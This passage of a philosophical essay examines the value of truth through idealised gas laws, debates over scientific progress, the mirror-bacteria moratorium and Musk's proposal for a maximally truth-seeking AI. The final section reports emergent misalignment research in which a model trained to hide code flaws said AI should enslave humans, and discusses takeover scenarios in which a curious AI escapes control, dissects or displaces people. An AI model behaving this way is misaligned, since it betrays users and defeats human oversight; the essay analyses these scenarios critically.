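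The philosopher Michael Strevens offers a milder explanation. He holds that an idealisation, a deliberately false simplifying assumption, shows which factors make no difference. Real molecules aren't perfect spheres, but their exact shape doesn't affect how pressure varies with volume, so calling them spheres does no harm. Elgin accepts much of this, but she thinks idealisation is an advantage and that Strevens's account shows only that it is permissible.

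Potochnik's view in *Abandoning Veritism* is close to Elgin's, but she is more careful about what is false. She separates the gas law, which is approximately true of many gases, from the assumption that molecules are points with no forces between them, which isn't approximately true of any. She argues that the assumption improves the explanation by being false, because an explanation has to help somebody understand as well as be accurate. Her best example is from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Biologists and political scientists both use it to explain why cooperation can pay, and both assume that successful strategies spread in proportion to their success. Bacteria don't inherit traits in quite this way, and governments don't inherit them at all. If a biologist adds the real genetics of a bacterium, her explanation becomes more accurate but no longer covers governments.

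Potochnik thinks veritism leaves certain facts about science unexplained, such as why scientists keep idealised explanations when they have more realistic ones, and why they give several explanations of the same thing. She doesn't claim to have proved veritism impossible. Scientists also choose what to explain according to their interests. In North America, for example, mountain bluebirds settle in burnt areas after a wildfire, and the more aggressive Western bluebirds later drive them out. One researcher may ask why Western bluebirds are so aggressive, and another why some of them stay at home, and each will simplify different things.

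The bluebirds are a problem only for a veritist who wants as many truths as possible about every bird. Someone who thinks some truths matter more than others already expects researchers to choose which questions to study. Veritists have a harder time explaining why scientists keep using the ideal gas law when they have a more accurate one.

### Are the falsehoods part of the understanding?

Veritists reply that nobody is deceived. Pritchard, in *Veritism and the Goal of Inquiry*, points out that scientists who use the gas law know it is an idealisation. They believe it is useful for understanding real gases, and that belief is true. If a student thought molecules really were points, we would doubt that she understood gases at all. Someone who loves truth should therefore be happy to use the law, as long as it helps her better understand how gases behave.

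This refutes the claim that understanding needs false *beliefs*, but Elgin can agree that chemists don't believe molecules have no size. She and Pritchard disagree about whether the false assumption is part of what a chemist understands or only a tool for understanding it. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* defends the second view, even as an interpretation of Elgin, and gives the falsehoods only instrumental value.

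We can test this by replacing the falsehood with a truth and seeing what is lost. Instead of saying "molecules have no size and don't attract one another", a teacher could say "in a thin gas, the size and attraction of the molecules change the pressure by less than one per cent". That is true of the gases in the second row of the table, and it explains why the ideal law works there. A pupil who grasps it seems to lose only a slightly easier calculation, and she also learns when to stop trusting the law.

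Elgin would probably object that the longer sentence draws attention to things that don't matter. She cites the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that people in conversation expect to hear no more than they need, and she thinks the same holds for understanding. If a teacher writes out an equation with ten terms and then tells the class to ignore eight of them, the pupils will wonder why she included those eight. The principle is good advice for teachers, and *ideal world versus real world teaching*, from the Harvard Graduate School of Education, recommends Elgin's ideas to those whose pupils distrust conclusions about an "ideal world". But a pupil who has learned both equations can see that the corrections in van der Waals's become tiny when *V* is large, and so can still find the pattern in the more accurate equation.

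She also needs the more accurate equation to know when the simpler one is misleading. Elgin says that if calculations with the gas law come out right, we have reason to think that the forces between molecules play no significant part. Consider carbon dioxide in the same one-litre container at 1,026 kelvin. The ideal law gives a pressure of 84.2 atmospheres, close to the 84.4 given by van der Waals's equation. But by van der Waals's equation, the size of the molecules raises the pressure by about 3.8 atmospheres and their attraction lowers it by about 3.6. Both effects matter a good deal, but because they nearly cancel, a chemist who had only the ideal law would conclude from its success that neither matters.

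Potochnik traces the need for idealisation partly to the limits of human minds, and Elgin resists this. She compares models to telescopes, which let people see what nobody could see before, rather than to spectacles, which only correct a defect. She says that even if we could calculate everything about a dripping tap, we might not notice that gravity makes no difference to the shape of the drop as it breaks. This is a good point, but it doesn't require our understanding to include any falsehood. To find out whether gravity makes a difference, we have to consider what would happen without it. "The drop would break in the same shape if there were no gravity" is a true claim about an imaginary situation, and even a mind that knew everything would have to know it.

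The gas law raises a further difficulty for this reply. Doyle, Egan and colleagues point out in *Non-Factive Understanding* that the derivation assumes a gas in equilibrium, or settled down. Molecules settle down by interacting, but the derivation also assumes that they don't interact. The imaginary situation is therefore not quite coherent, so we can't simply treat the law as a truth about what would happen in it. A veritist probably has to say that the derivation is a recipe that gives nearly true answers for real gases, and that a fuller theory explains why the recipe works.

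Pritchard's defence mostly succeeds. The chemist ends up understanding how pressure depends on other things in real gases, and there is a truth about how it does. Potochnik herself says that explanations must meet some standard of accuracy. She denies that a model is a true account of the gas just because it is true about a pattern, and she is right that real gases don't consist of points. But the accuracy view requires minds to represent the world well, and patterns are part of the world. It doesn't require every sentence in a textbook to be true. Its defenders do have to give up the idea that replacing a simplification with a more accurate statement always improves a mind. A pupil who has to learn ten terms before she has understood one may end up knowing less about gases.

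### Truth, observation, problems or significance

Realists hold that science aims at a true account of the world, including the parts we can't observe. Bas van Fraassen argued instead, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. In his view, a scientist who accepts the theory of gas molecules has to believe that gauges and thermometers will read as the theory implies, but she needn't believe that molecules exist.

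Van Fraassen doesn't mind that the gas law wrongly treats molecules as points, but the law also gets pressure gauge readings wrong. It is therefore not empirically adequate, and he has to explain why chemists keep it much as a realist would, by its usefulness. His aim for science is also still a kind of truth, limited to what can be observed. The two peoples described earlier have theories of the night sky that predict eclipses equally well, though only one theory is true. If both theories fit everything observable, van Fraassen would say that both peoples have achieved what science aims at. Someone who holds the accuracy view would still think that the people with the false theory had missed something good.

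Larry Laudan gave truth an even smaller role in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He thought that science aims to solve problems, and that a theory can solve a problem without being true. He argued that scientists can tell whether they have solved a problem, but not whether their theories are true or even getting closer to the truth, and that a goal is a poor guide if nobody can tell whether they are reaching it. The gas law fits this account well, because it solves the problem of why the pressure in a tyre rises on a hot day, whatever molecules are like.

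Laudan's account counts too much as progress, however, because people can solve problems that rest on false beliefs. Alexander Bird gives the example of a medieval belief that hot goat's blood splits diamonds. A scholar who explained how the blood did this would have solved a problem by the standards of his time, but he would hardly have advanced science. In *Understanding the Progress of Science*, McCoy keeps the attractive part of Laudan's account by treating problem-solving as a way to measure understanding, which he considers the main cognitive aim of science. The scholar's solution is then not progress, because the blood doesn't split diamonds and so there was nothing to understand.

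Philip Kitcher accepts that science discovers truths, but in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) he denies that it aims at "the truth", because there are too many truths and most are worthless. He thinks science aims at significant truths, and that their significance depends on what people need and wonder about. He compares theories to maps. A map of the London Underground gets the distances wrong but shows the connections correctly, and passengers want to know the connections. Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" if it pursues the questions that citizens would choose together after learning what is possible and listening to one another's needs.

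Of these accounts, Kitcher's fits best with the conclusion about grains of sand, because it offers a possible source for the weights on different truths. It also means that scientists don't set those weights alone. A well-informed public might prefer a thousand dull facts about crop disease to one deep fact about the early universe, and Kitcher would have to accept that. Someone who thinks the deep fact is better for its own sake can try to persuade the others, but her view is only one among many.

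### What counts as progress

Philosophers have argued about scientific progress in similar terms. Ilkka Niiniluoto, whose measure of truthlikeness came up earlier, holds that science progresses when its theories get closer to the truth. This view explains why van der Waals's equation was an advance even though it is false.

Bird objects that getting closer to the truth isn't enough for progress. He imagines a community that uses a hopeless method, such as astrology, and by an extraordinary fluke arrives at a series of true beliefs. Later someone shows them that the method is worthless, and they give the beliefs up. If progress means having more truth, they progressed when they gained the beliefs and regressed when they gave them up. Bird finds both results absurd. He concludes that progress is the accumulation of knowledge, which requires good reasons as well as truth. Niiniluoto has replied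 that beliefs without any justification don't belong to science, so his account shouldn't have to cover them.

Niiniluoto's reply protects his account by narrowing it. A better answer uses the distinction in *Understanding scientific progress* (Dellsén 2021) between changes that are improvements in themselves and changes that only make later improvements more likely. When the community gave up its lucky beliefs, its beliefs became less accurate, but its methods became far better, and better methods should bring more truth in the end. We can then admire what the community did without denying that it lost something. This won't satisfy Bird, who thinks the lucky beliefs were no achievement at all, just as Pritchard sees no value in the roulette player's lucky guess.

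Dellsén's own view, which he calls the noetic account, is that science progresses when scientists publish results that enable people to understand more. He defines understanding as grasping an accurate and comprehensive model of what depends on what. His example is an object of mass *m* that sits on a table and is attached to a spring. Someone pulls the object a distance *x* and lets go. If only the spring acts on the object, its acceleration is −*kx*/*m*, where *k* is the spring's stiffness. So the acceleration depends on the object's mass but not on its volume. This model is slightly false, because the object also rubs against the table, but it still gives some understanding because it covers a lot with only a small error. Correcting for friction adds a term that doesn't depend on the mass, so anyone who makes the correction also learns something new about friction.

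Dellsén thus agrees with Elgin that a falsehood can increase understanding, but he measures understanding partly by accuracy and says that removing the falsehood increases understanding further. By his standard, a chemist who grasps van der Waals's equation understands carbon dioxide better than one who grasps only the ideal gas law. This seems right, provided she grasps the equation and hasn't just memorised it.

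Bird's account and Dellsén's differ on Albert Einstein's work of 1905. Einstein explained why tiny particles jiggle in water by supposing that water molecules keep hitting them. Many physicists still doubted that molecules existed, so arguably nobody yet *knew* that this was the explanation. Dellsén counts the work as immediate progress because it made the jiggling intelligible, while Bird has to say that the progress came later or that Einstein's evidence was better than it looked. Emmerson observes in *Understanding and scientific progress* that Dellsén's noetic account gives justification no role. Bird's astrologers are therefore a problem for it too, because they would have made progress on this account if their lucky beliefs had included a correct model of the planets and they had published it.

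Philosophers had not settled the question by 2026. In *Learning Curves in Orbit*, Stuart and Winters (2026) still list truth, knowledge, understanding and problem-solving as candidates for what increases when science progresses, and they treat it as equally open whether a scientist, a discipline or the whole species makes the progress. The noetic account has become one of the main contenders, and there are newer ones. Jacob Stegenga, for example, proposes that progress depends on justification alone, so scientists progress when they have better reasons for their claims, even false ones. On the gas law, his proposal and the noetic account would both credit van der Waals with progress, but for different reasons.

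Counting words doesn't settle whether science aims at the truth either. The education writer Stephen Downes reports an analysis of thousands of scientific articles in the digital library JSTOR, which found that scientists write "knowledge" and "understanding" significantly more often than "truth". But nobody can know something false, so a scientist who says she wants knowledge also wants truth.

### The aims of scientists, of science and of those who pay

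All these accounts concern the aim of science, which is different from scientists' motives. Dellsén notes in *Scientific Progress* that scientists may want to publish in *Nature*, win a Nobel prize or earn more money, and that science doesn't progress just because they succeed. Van Fraassen made a similar point about chess players, who may play for fame or money although the aim of the game is checkmate.

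A group of scientists with other motives can even be more likely to find the truth than a group who love it. Suppose that a hundred chemists want to find the structure of a molecule, and that one method looks more promising than another. If each chooses the method most likely to work, nobody will try the other. But a chemist who wants a prize may choose the less promising method because she would have fewer rivals. Kitcher argued in 1990 that ambition can spread scientists across different methods in this way and so make the community more likely to find the answer. Pritchard's inquirer, who loves truth for its own sake, may be admirable, but a community needn't consist of people like her to become more accurate.

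The people who fund science have their own interests, and we miss the effects of those interests if we look only at what scientists intend. A company that makes refrigerators may fund research on gases to sell more refrigerators, so it will want accurate figures, but only for the gases it uses. Its interest affects which truths scientists find, but doesn't make the figures any less true. The danger is greater when a funder would profit from a false result. A company that sells a drug gains from a favourable trial whether or not the drug works.

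It is harder to say what aim science itself could have, since nobody adopted one for it in the way that members adopt an aim for their club. Darrell Rowbottom argues that science has no aim, and that claims about progress can only express the standards of the people who make them. Dellsén agrees that science probably has no aim but rejects Rowbottom's view of progress, because a thing can improve without getting closer to any aim of its own. For example, a knife has no aims but improves when someone sharpens it, and a man who is trying to ruin his health gets better if a friend hides his cigarettes.

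Dellsén also imagines a science whose only aim is to subordinate most of humanity to a small group, which it does by publishing fraudulent papers claiming that some races are inferior. This science would achieve its aim, but nobody should pay for that sort of progress. He thinks philosophers who argue about progress should ask what research is worth doing and deserves a good deal of public money.

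Dellsén's argument matters for the accuracy view because many people defend the value of truth by arguing that science aims at it. But an institution can aim at something worthless, so even if everyone agreed that science aims at truth, the accuracy view would still need a separate argument that truth is good. For the same reason, the view isn't refuted if science turns out to aim at something else, or at nothing.

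### If the aim is understanding

Pritchard (2024) argues in *Understanding and veritism* that even if scientists should aim at understanding, this changes little. If an expert gives an inquirer the right answer but it makes no sense to her, she should keep inquiring, and Pritchard thinks a love of truth is what would make her do so. Similarly, *The truth about better understanding?* argues that a theory tying understanding strictly to truth can explain why false theories have helped science to improve and why scientists need idealisations.

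Still, Dellsén defines understanding by both accuracy and comprehensiveness, and more of one can mean less of the other. A physicist might have a nearly perfect model of one spring, or a rougher model of every spring. Someone who aims only at accuracy has no obvious reason to prefer the rougher model, but for most purposes it gives more understanding. If a defender of the accuracy view replies that covering more of the world also brings us closer to the truth, she is no longer using "accuracy" to mean a lack of error. It would be clearer to say that the good she has in mind is understanding, and that accuracy is one part of it.

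That would fit the examples of the two worlds and the grains of sand, which suggest that the strongest cases for final value involve understanding or truths that somebody cares about. It would also make her view harder to apply. An examiner can mark a pupil's answers about gas pressures right or wrong, but to find out whether the pupil understands gases, he has to ask what would happen if the container were smaller or the gas were different, and why. A pupil who has memorised van der Waals's figures could do better on the first test than one who understands the ideal law, and much worse on the second.

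The defender must also decide whose understanding to count. Dellsén counts what published results enable people to understand, so a discovery that chemists keep secret adds nothing, however well they understand it. But on his account, a published result that everyone could understand counts as progress even if nobody reads it. For someone who thinks it good that minds represent the world well, the unread result has no final value yet, because it has changed nobody's mind. She has a reason to fund teachers as well as laboratories, and to keep the ideal gas law in schoolbooks as long as it helps pupils understand real gases.

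## Mirror bacteria: when scientists choose not to find out

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create bacteria built entirely from mirror-image molecules, although some of them had long hoped to do so. Funders usually turn down a proposal because the question is dull or the method is poor, but the scientists asked them to turn down this research because it might succeed.

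Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the opposite. It couldn't evolve from existing life, so it will exist only if somebody makes it. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) writes that scientists might be able to make one in ten to 30 years.

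Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules. Adamala and colleagues feared that the defences of people, animals and plants would respond weakly to a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check wouldn't infect or eat it. They couldn't rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in a large share of species, including humans. They doubted that safeguards would hold, because even high-security laboratories have accidents and somebody could remove the safeguards on purpose. Most of them had been sceptical of the danger at first, and they admitted that their analysis was uncertain.

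They asked for a ban on research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and for funders to refuse to pay for it, unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also wanted limits on a few of the steps toward creating mirror bacteria. They did not want new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules, which might make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

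The people who made the request included researchers whose own work it would affect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants in 2019 for work towards mirror cells. Kate Adamala, the first author of the appeal, was one of the lead researchers.

### Objections and official decisions

Some scientists think the warning went beyond the evidence. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports on a workshop held in September 2025 at the request of a fund that several of the appeal's authors advise. One participant, Karl Thompson, said that significant evidence about the threat was lacking. Nicholas Adams suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism, and Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to settle on measures to reduce the risk.

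The evidence is uneven. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work on a mirror bacterium, but that it is less certain whether the bacterium could escape the immune system. Some of the sugars that immune systems use to recognise invaders already differ in handedness between species, so our immune systems may cope better than the appeal suggests.

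Other critics question the scientists' motives. The campaign site GMWatch quotes a physician, Dave Atkinson, who called the appeal "virtue signalling", and another critic who thought talking about a hypothetical danger let scientists avoid awkward questions about the origin of COVID. Even if some of the scientists had such motives, that would not change what a mirror bacterium would do.

People also disagree about the practical question of where to stop. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert whom Ireland interviewed, thinks it is simple to ask that nobody try to create mirror life. But one component of a mirror cell would make useful drug molecules easier to produce. Fady would prefer that nobody make this component, though he could accept it if researchers never took the next step. Others think that not making it would sacrifice valuable medicine.

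Official bodies have mostly tried to distinguish mirror molecules from mirror organisms. The UK government's *Mirror life*, an advice note based on a January 2025 expert meeting, discusses why regulators need this distinction to avoid stifling useful research. Later that year, participants at a conference on the future of biotechnology signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In 2026, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* warned of possible catastrophic harm, and the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international guardrails well before anyone could create such an organism.

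In July 2026, NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced a ban on US federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. A footnote in ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) adds the creation of mirror organisms to the definition. The ban covers only federal funding, as CITI Program points out, so it doesn't stop privately funded work. No binding worldwide ban exists, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, whose author helped host a conference on the subject in Singapore that September.

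Scientists had argued about dangerous research before. In 2011 it emerged that Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered a bird-flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked journals to leave out the details but later changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Influenza researchers meanwhile paused such experiments for about a year, until January 2013. Defenders of the work said it would help health officials spot a dangerous strain early. The 2026 policy now rules out federal funding for such experiments, as Wain-Hobson (2026) notes with approval in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. Some experts in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear that such limits will leave the United States less prepared for the next outbreak.

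### Can a truth be dangerous?

In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Somebody with the right equipment might use an accurate sequence to make the virus. Bostrom pointed out that the idea of a weapon can be hazardous even without a blueprint, and that drawing attention to something already public can be hazardous too.

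Most of the fear about mirror bacteria is about the organism itself, not what scientists would learn from it. If one escaped from a laboratory, it would be just as infectious if nobody had learned anything from it. Similarly, if a geologist wanted to blow up a dam to study the flood, people would object to the flood and not to her measurements. But the method for making a mirror bacterium would be an information hazard, because other people could copy it.

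The warning was hazardous because it might give somebody the idea for a new weapon. The scientists published it anyway, along with a 299-page technical report. One reason, given in the forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world*, is that people can avoid the threat only if they all know about it. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* adds that secrecy wouldn't work, because the materials and skills are available around the world, and that openness makes governments less likely to misjudge one another.

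Information hazards are no objection to the accuracy view. Like Stich's example of the airline passenger, they show that a truth can do harm, but a harmful truth can still have value.

Philip Kitcher, who thinks science aims at truths that matter to people, argues in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* that scientists don't have an unlimited right to look for them. He considers research into whether people of one race or sex are naturally less able than others. In a society with a long history of prejudice, he argues, people will treat weak evidence for such a claim as strong, and will be slow to give up the claim when the evidence goes against it. So the research will probably hurt people who are already badly off, even if every study is honest and the claim is false.

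Defenders of such research often appeal to John Stuart Mill's argument for free discussion. But Mill also held that the freedom most worth having is the freedom to pursue our own good in our own way. Kitcher concludes that when an inquiry threatens this freedom for people who have little of it, the ideal of free inquiry can't justify the inquiry, and scientists ought not to pursue it. He still opposes a legal ban, because many people would conclude that the authorities were hiding an unwelcome truth.

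Kitcher's conclusion is easier to accept for mirror bacteria than for his own example. Someone might reply to him that good research could also correct the prejudice, but the harm from an escaped microbe wouldn't depend on how people interpreted the results. A ban would also be less likely to backfire, since few people have a grudge that mirror bacteria would seem to justify. And Kitcher can accept that truth has value, as long as he holds that a person's freedom to live her life matters more than a biologist's freedom to investigate.

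### What the scientists gave up

Scientists also give up some knowledge by not making the bacterium. The Straits Times observes that nobody can confirm certain fears, such as that a mirror bacterium would spread unchecked in the wild, without creating one. If everyone respects the appeal, scientists may never learn whether its warnings were right.

Wrenn, who suspects that truth has no value of its own, could say that this is no loss in itself, and the appeal gives him some support. Adamala and colleagues consider two possible benefits of mirror bacteria, manufacturing useful molecules and delivering treatments inside the body, and argue that there are other ways to achieve both. They don't mention what biologists would learn. WHO does, when it finds few benefits "beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambitions", but its wording makes the wish to know sound like just another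 desire to satisfy.

However, the scientists still write as if knowledge is valuable. They say that much research on synthetic cells has great value for basic science and should continue. Two of them, Adamala and Glass, explain in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, an article in a magazine for biologists, that they took up synthetic biology because people can learn so much about life by trying to rebuild it, and that they began working towards a mirror cell in about 2018. They want as few limits on intellectual curiosity as possible and call mirror life an exception to the rule, which they would not have needed to do if they thought the discovery worthless.

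The scientists mainly argue in their appeal that the limited benefits can't justify the risks. They are weighing one against the other, as people do with a good that other things can outweigh. Their reasons therefore fit best with the view that knowledge counts for something but safety counts for more in this case.

But the comparison doesn't show that knowledge has *final* value. Adamala and Glass defend free research by pointing to malaria drugs and new materials that nobody foresaw, which are reasons to value knowledge for what it leads to. Two biologists could sign the same appeal even if one regretted losing a deep fact about life and the other regretted losing only the inventions that might have come from it.

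We also can't learn much from this case about how much knowledge is worth, because the danger is so large. Suppose, using invented figures, that a mirror bacterium had a one in a thousand chance of killing a billion people. The expected loss would be a million lives. Someone could value the discovery as highly as everything physicists learned in the last ten years and still refuse to create the bacterium.

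The scientists also gave up less than they might have. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* lists several conditions that made their restraint possible: the field was small, investors had put no money into mirror life, and no government had committed itself to being first. Biologists already expect that a mirror bacterium with suitable food would work just like its ordinary counterpart, so making one would mostly confirm what they believe. The bird-flu experiments are a harder case, because the knowledge they produced might have saved lives.

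### If truth came first

Someone who made truth the supreme aim could agree with the scientists for a different reason, which is that a catastrophe might end all inquiry. Suppose a mirror bacterium would teach people as much as one ordinary year of research, and that research would otherwise continue for ten thousand years. Ending inquiry would then lose ten thousand times as much knowledge as the experiment would gain, so she should refuse the experiment if its chance of ending inquiry were greater than one in ten thousand. Nobody could recall a mirror bacterium once it had spread, but she would lose little by waiting, because a later generation with better defences could still make one.

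Adamala and colleagues don't make this argument themselves. They write about deadly infections and irreversible damage to ecosystems, and never about the harm to science. If asked why it would be bad for a microbe to kill half the people on earth, they would presumably mention the deaths before the unfinished experiments.

The difference affects what people should do when a disaster would not stop science. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, and research went on. If an experiment would probably cause another pandemic of that size, but would also teach biologists far more than the victims could ever have learned, someone who put truth above everything else would have to approve of it. She could count the victims' deaths only as a loss of knowledge, so the death of a person who was never going to learn much would hardly count. Such a view is very hard to believe,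 and a defender of the accuracy view need not hold it.

A person who treats truth only as a limit on what she may do can accept the appeal without any calculation, because she has no duty to build a bacterium to learn how it behaves. But the same limit means she couldn't exaggerate the danger to frighten funders, even if doing so saved lives.

She wouldn't need to exaggerate. A biologist can think there is only a five per cent chance that mirror bacteria would spread as the scientists fear, and still want nobody to make them. Evidence is missing, as Thompson complains, so we shouldn't be confident of a catastrophe, but that is a poor reason to go ahead in the meantime. Some of the evidence is safe to collect. Fady's organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has listed questions for researchers, and he thinks the most important is whether an immune system would fail to detect a mirror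 bacterium. Biologists can investigate this by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without making anything that could reproduce. Anyone who wants people to have accurate beliefs about mirror life has good reason to pay for those experiments.

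## Elon Musk's proposal for a maximally truth-seeking AI

Elon Musk has proposed building an AI that would put truth above everything else. In April 2023 he announced a rival to ChatGPT called TruthGPT, a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". According to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), he thought an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. That July he introduced a new company, xAI, and Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that it would build "a good AGI with the overarching purpose of just trying to understand the universe". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.

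xAI released a chatbot called Grok and put it on X, the social network that Musk owns. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. In its prospectus for investors, SpaceX (2026) calls Grok a truth-seeking model and defines truth seeking as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", based on evidence, logic, data and first principles. This would do as a definition of good science. The mission in SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* is more modest still, to build tools that help researchers solve problems.

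The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* quotes a video in which Musk makes a much stronger claim, that "maximally curious AI is the safest AI". He gave his fullest explanation to Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Musk expects that humans will eventually have less than one per cent of all intelligence, and he thinks it foolish to assume that they could control the rest. He thinks the most they can do is give AI good values, and the best aim he can think of for it is to understand the universe.

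In August 2026 Musk told employees of Cursor, a company SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably escape human control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that if nobody can control the machine, it hardly matters who builds it. But it could matter a lot if the machine kept the aim its builders gave it, as adults may keep the values their parents taught them. The weakness in Musk's plan is that nobody could correct a mistake in that aim afterwards. SpaceX may also not be first. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he said his unreleased Grok 4.8 was not as good as a rival model from Anthropic.

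Musk doesn't seem to treat truth as the highest good. He told Patel that people should do whatever gives consciousness and intelligence the largest future. He wants the machine to seek truth for its own sake because he expects that to have good effects. This position is consistent, and Williams said much the same about truthfulness in a society. But it makes Musk's proposal depend on a prediction about what such a machine would do.

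### Lies and other people's morals

Musk wants AI to aim at truth partly because he thinks teaching it to lie is dangerous. He told Patel that a machine programmed to say things it doesn't believe could go insane and do terrible things. His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In Musk's reading, HAL is ordered to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them learn what it is, so it decides to kill them and deliver their bodies.

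Musk's worry has some better support than a film. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws and not to mention them. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers used the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a class. The alarming answers therefore apparently came from training the model to betray the user, not from the code itself.

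This is a good reason not to train a machine to deceive people, but it isn't a reason to make truth its supreme aim. A nurse can be perfectly honest without wanting to understand the universe, because honesty of this kind is a limit on what she may do. A "politically correct" chatbot doesn't necessarily lie either, since it can decline to answer a question without asserting anything false.

Musk's other reason is that anyone who programs morality into a machine has to decide whose morality to use. The blogger Scott Alexander rejects Musk's plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) but agrees with him on this point. He thinks giving AI exactly the values of San Francisco professionals in 2023 would be bad even for people who share those values, because it might end moral progress.

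But choosing to make a machine maximally curious also means choosing its values. Musk seems to add others when curiosity isn't enough. When Patel asked whether humans could expect anything better than the reserves that people keep for chimpanzees, Musk said he would tell Grok to remember its "daddy" and to expand human consciousness. This is a moral instruction, and it is rather partial. According to Fortune (2026), he told SpaceX's employees in August 2026 that Grok would be trained on them and would inherit their "thoughts and ideas and beliefs". That comes close to choosing his employees' morality for Grok.

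Musk also fears that teaching an AI what is good teaches it what is bad, and that it could then easily flip from one to the other. Alexander found little evidence of this in 2023. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and he could not get it to praise Hitler even after asking it for kind words about a series of other historical figures. The experiment by Betley and colleagues makes the fear more reasonable than it looked then. But Alexander points out that a curious AI would be no safer, because it could flip from loving interesting things to loving boring ones, and sterilise the earth to make it more like the moon.

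### Would a curious machine keep us?

The safety argument has three steps:

1. The AI's final aim is to understand the universe.
2. Humans are more interesting than lifeless matter, so an AI with this aim will want to learn about them.
3. It will therefore preserve humans and let them flourish.

We can begin with the last step, supposing that the first two are true. Musk argues that a curious mind would want to see where humanity goes next. He says that Mars is mostly rocks and Earth is much more interesting. Destroying humanity would provide material for only a few more robots, all copies of existing ones, and everything that people might have become would be lost.

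Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly as a result. A curious machine might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group, to compare the two. Or it might lose interest in happy people after a while. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then went back to measuring how long rats swim before they drown.

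When Patel mentioned chimpanzees, Musk answered that humans could have exterminated them but have chosen to protect them. This doesn't help his case much, because humans don't protect chimpanzees out of curiosity. For decades, scientists who wanted to understand hepatitis infected chimpanzees with it. The people who stopped this were no more curious than those scientists, but they cared about the chimpanzees.

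A machine whose only goal was to learn what people are like wouldn't need many of them either. A pollster with a random sample of ten thousand people can usually estimate the share who hold an opinion to within one percentage point. A sample of a million would narrow this to a tenth of a point, and the other eight billion people would add almost nothing. Alexander suggests that the machine might dissect a few thousand humans and then run simulations, and that it would use crude ones if they took fewer resources, like the simulated citizens in a computer game who care only about traffic.

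Musk's best reply is that he is talking about the future of a civilisation, not an average. There is only one human history, and perhaps no simulation could predict it without reproducing it in full. Anyone who wants to know how it turns out would then have to let it continue. This gives the machine some reason to preserve us and not to interfere, but no reason to help. A historian who could watch the Black Death unnoticed would learn less about it if she handed out antibiotics. So even if the machine kept humanity going, it might let people suffer.

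Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, argue that we couldn't count on being preserved at all. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that happy, healthy and free humans are not an efficient way of producing truths. The land and energy that support us could be used for laboratories and computers instead.

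Musk could answer that a powerful machine would give up very little by sparing us. The earth catches less than one two-billionth of the sun's light, so a machine that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us ours. If it cared about humans even slightly, that might be enough. This answer is strong if the machine weighs several goods, but weak if it maximises only understanding. However much sunlight such a maximiser already had, it would take the earth's share too if powering computers with it produced more understanding than feeding people. There would also be an early period when most of the machine's resources came from the earth, and supporting us then would take a much larger share of them.

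SpaceX's prospectus gives a more promising version of the aim, which is that Grok should enable *humanity* to understand the universe. This requires that humans exist and that the machine tell us what it finds. A machine that aimed only at its own understanding could lie to us whenever that helped it learn, as psychologists sometimes mislead volunteers. Still, a machine that maximised human understanding might make everyone study for sixteen hours a day, and it would place no value on people who can't learn physics. We would want it to have other aims too, and we would then face Musk's question about whose morality to use again.

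### What counts as interesting?

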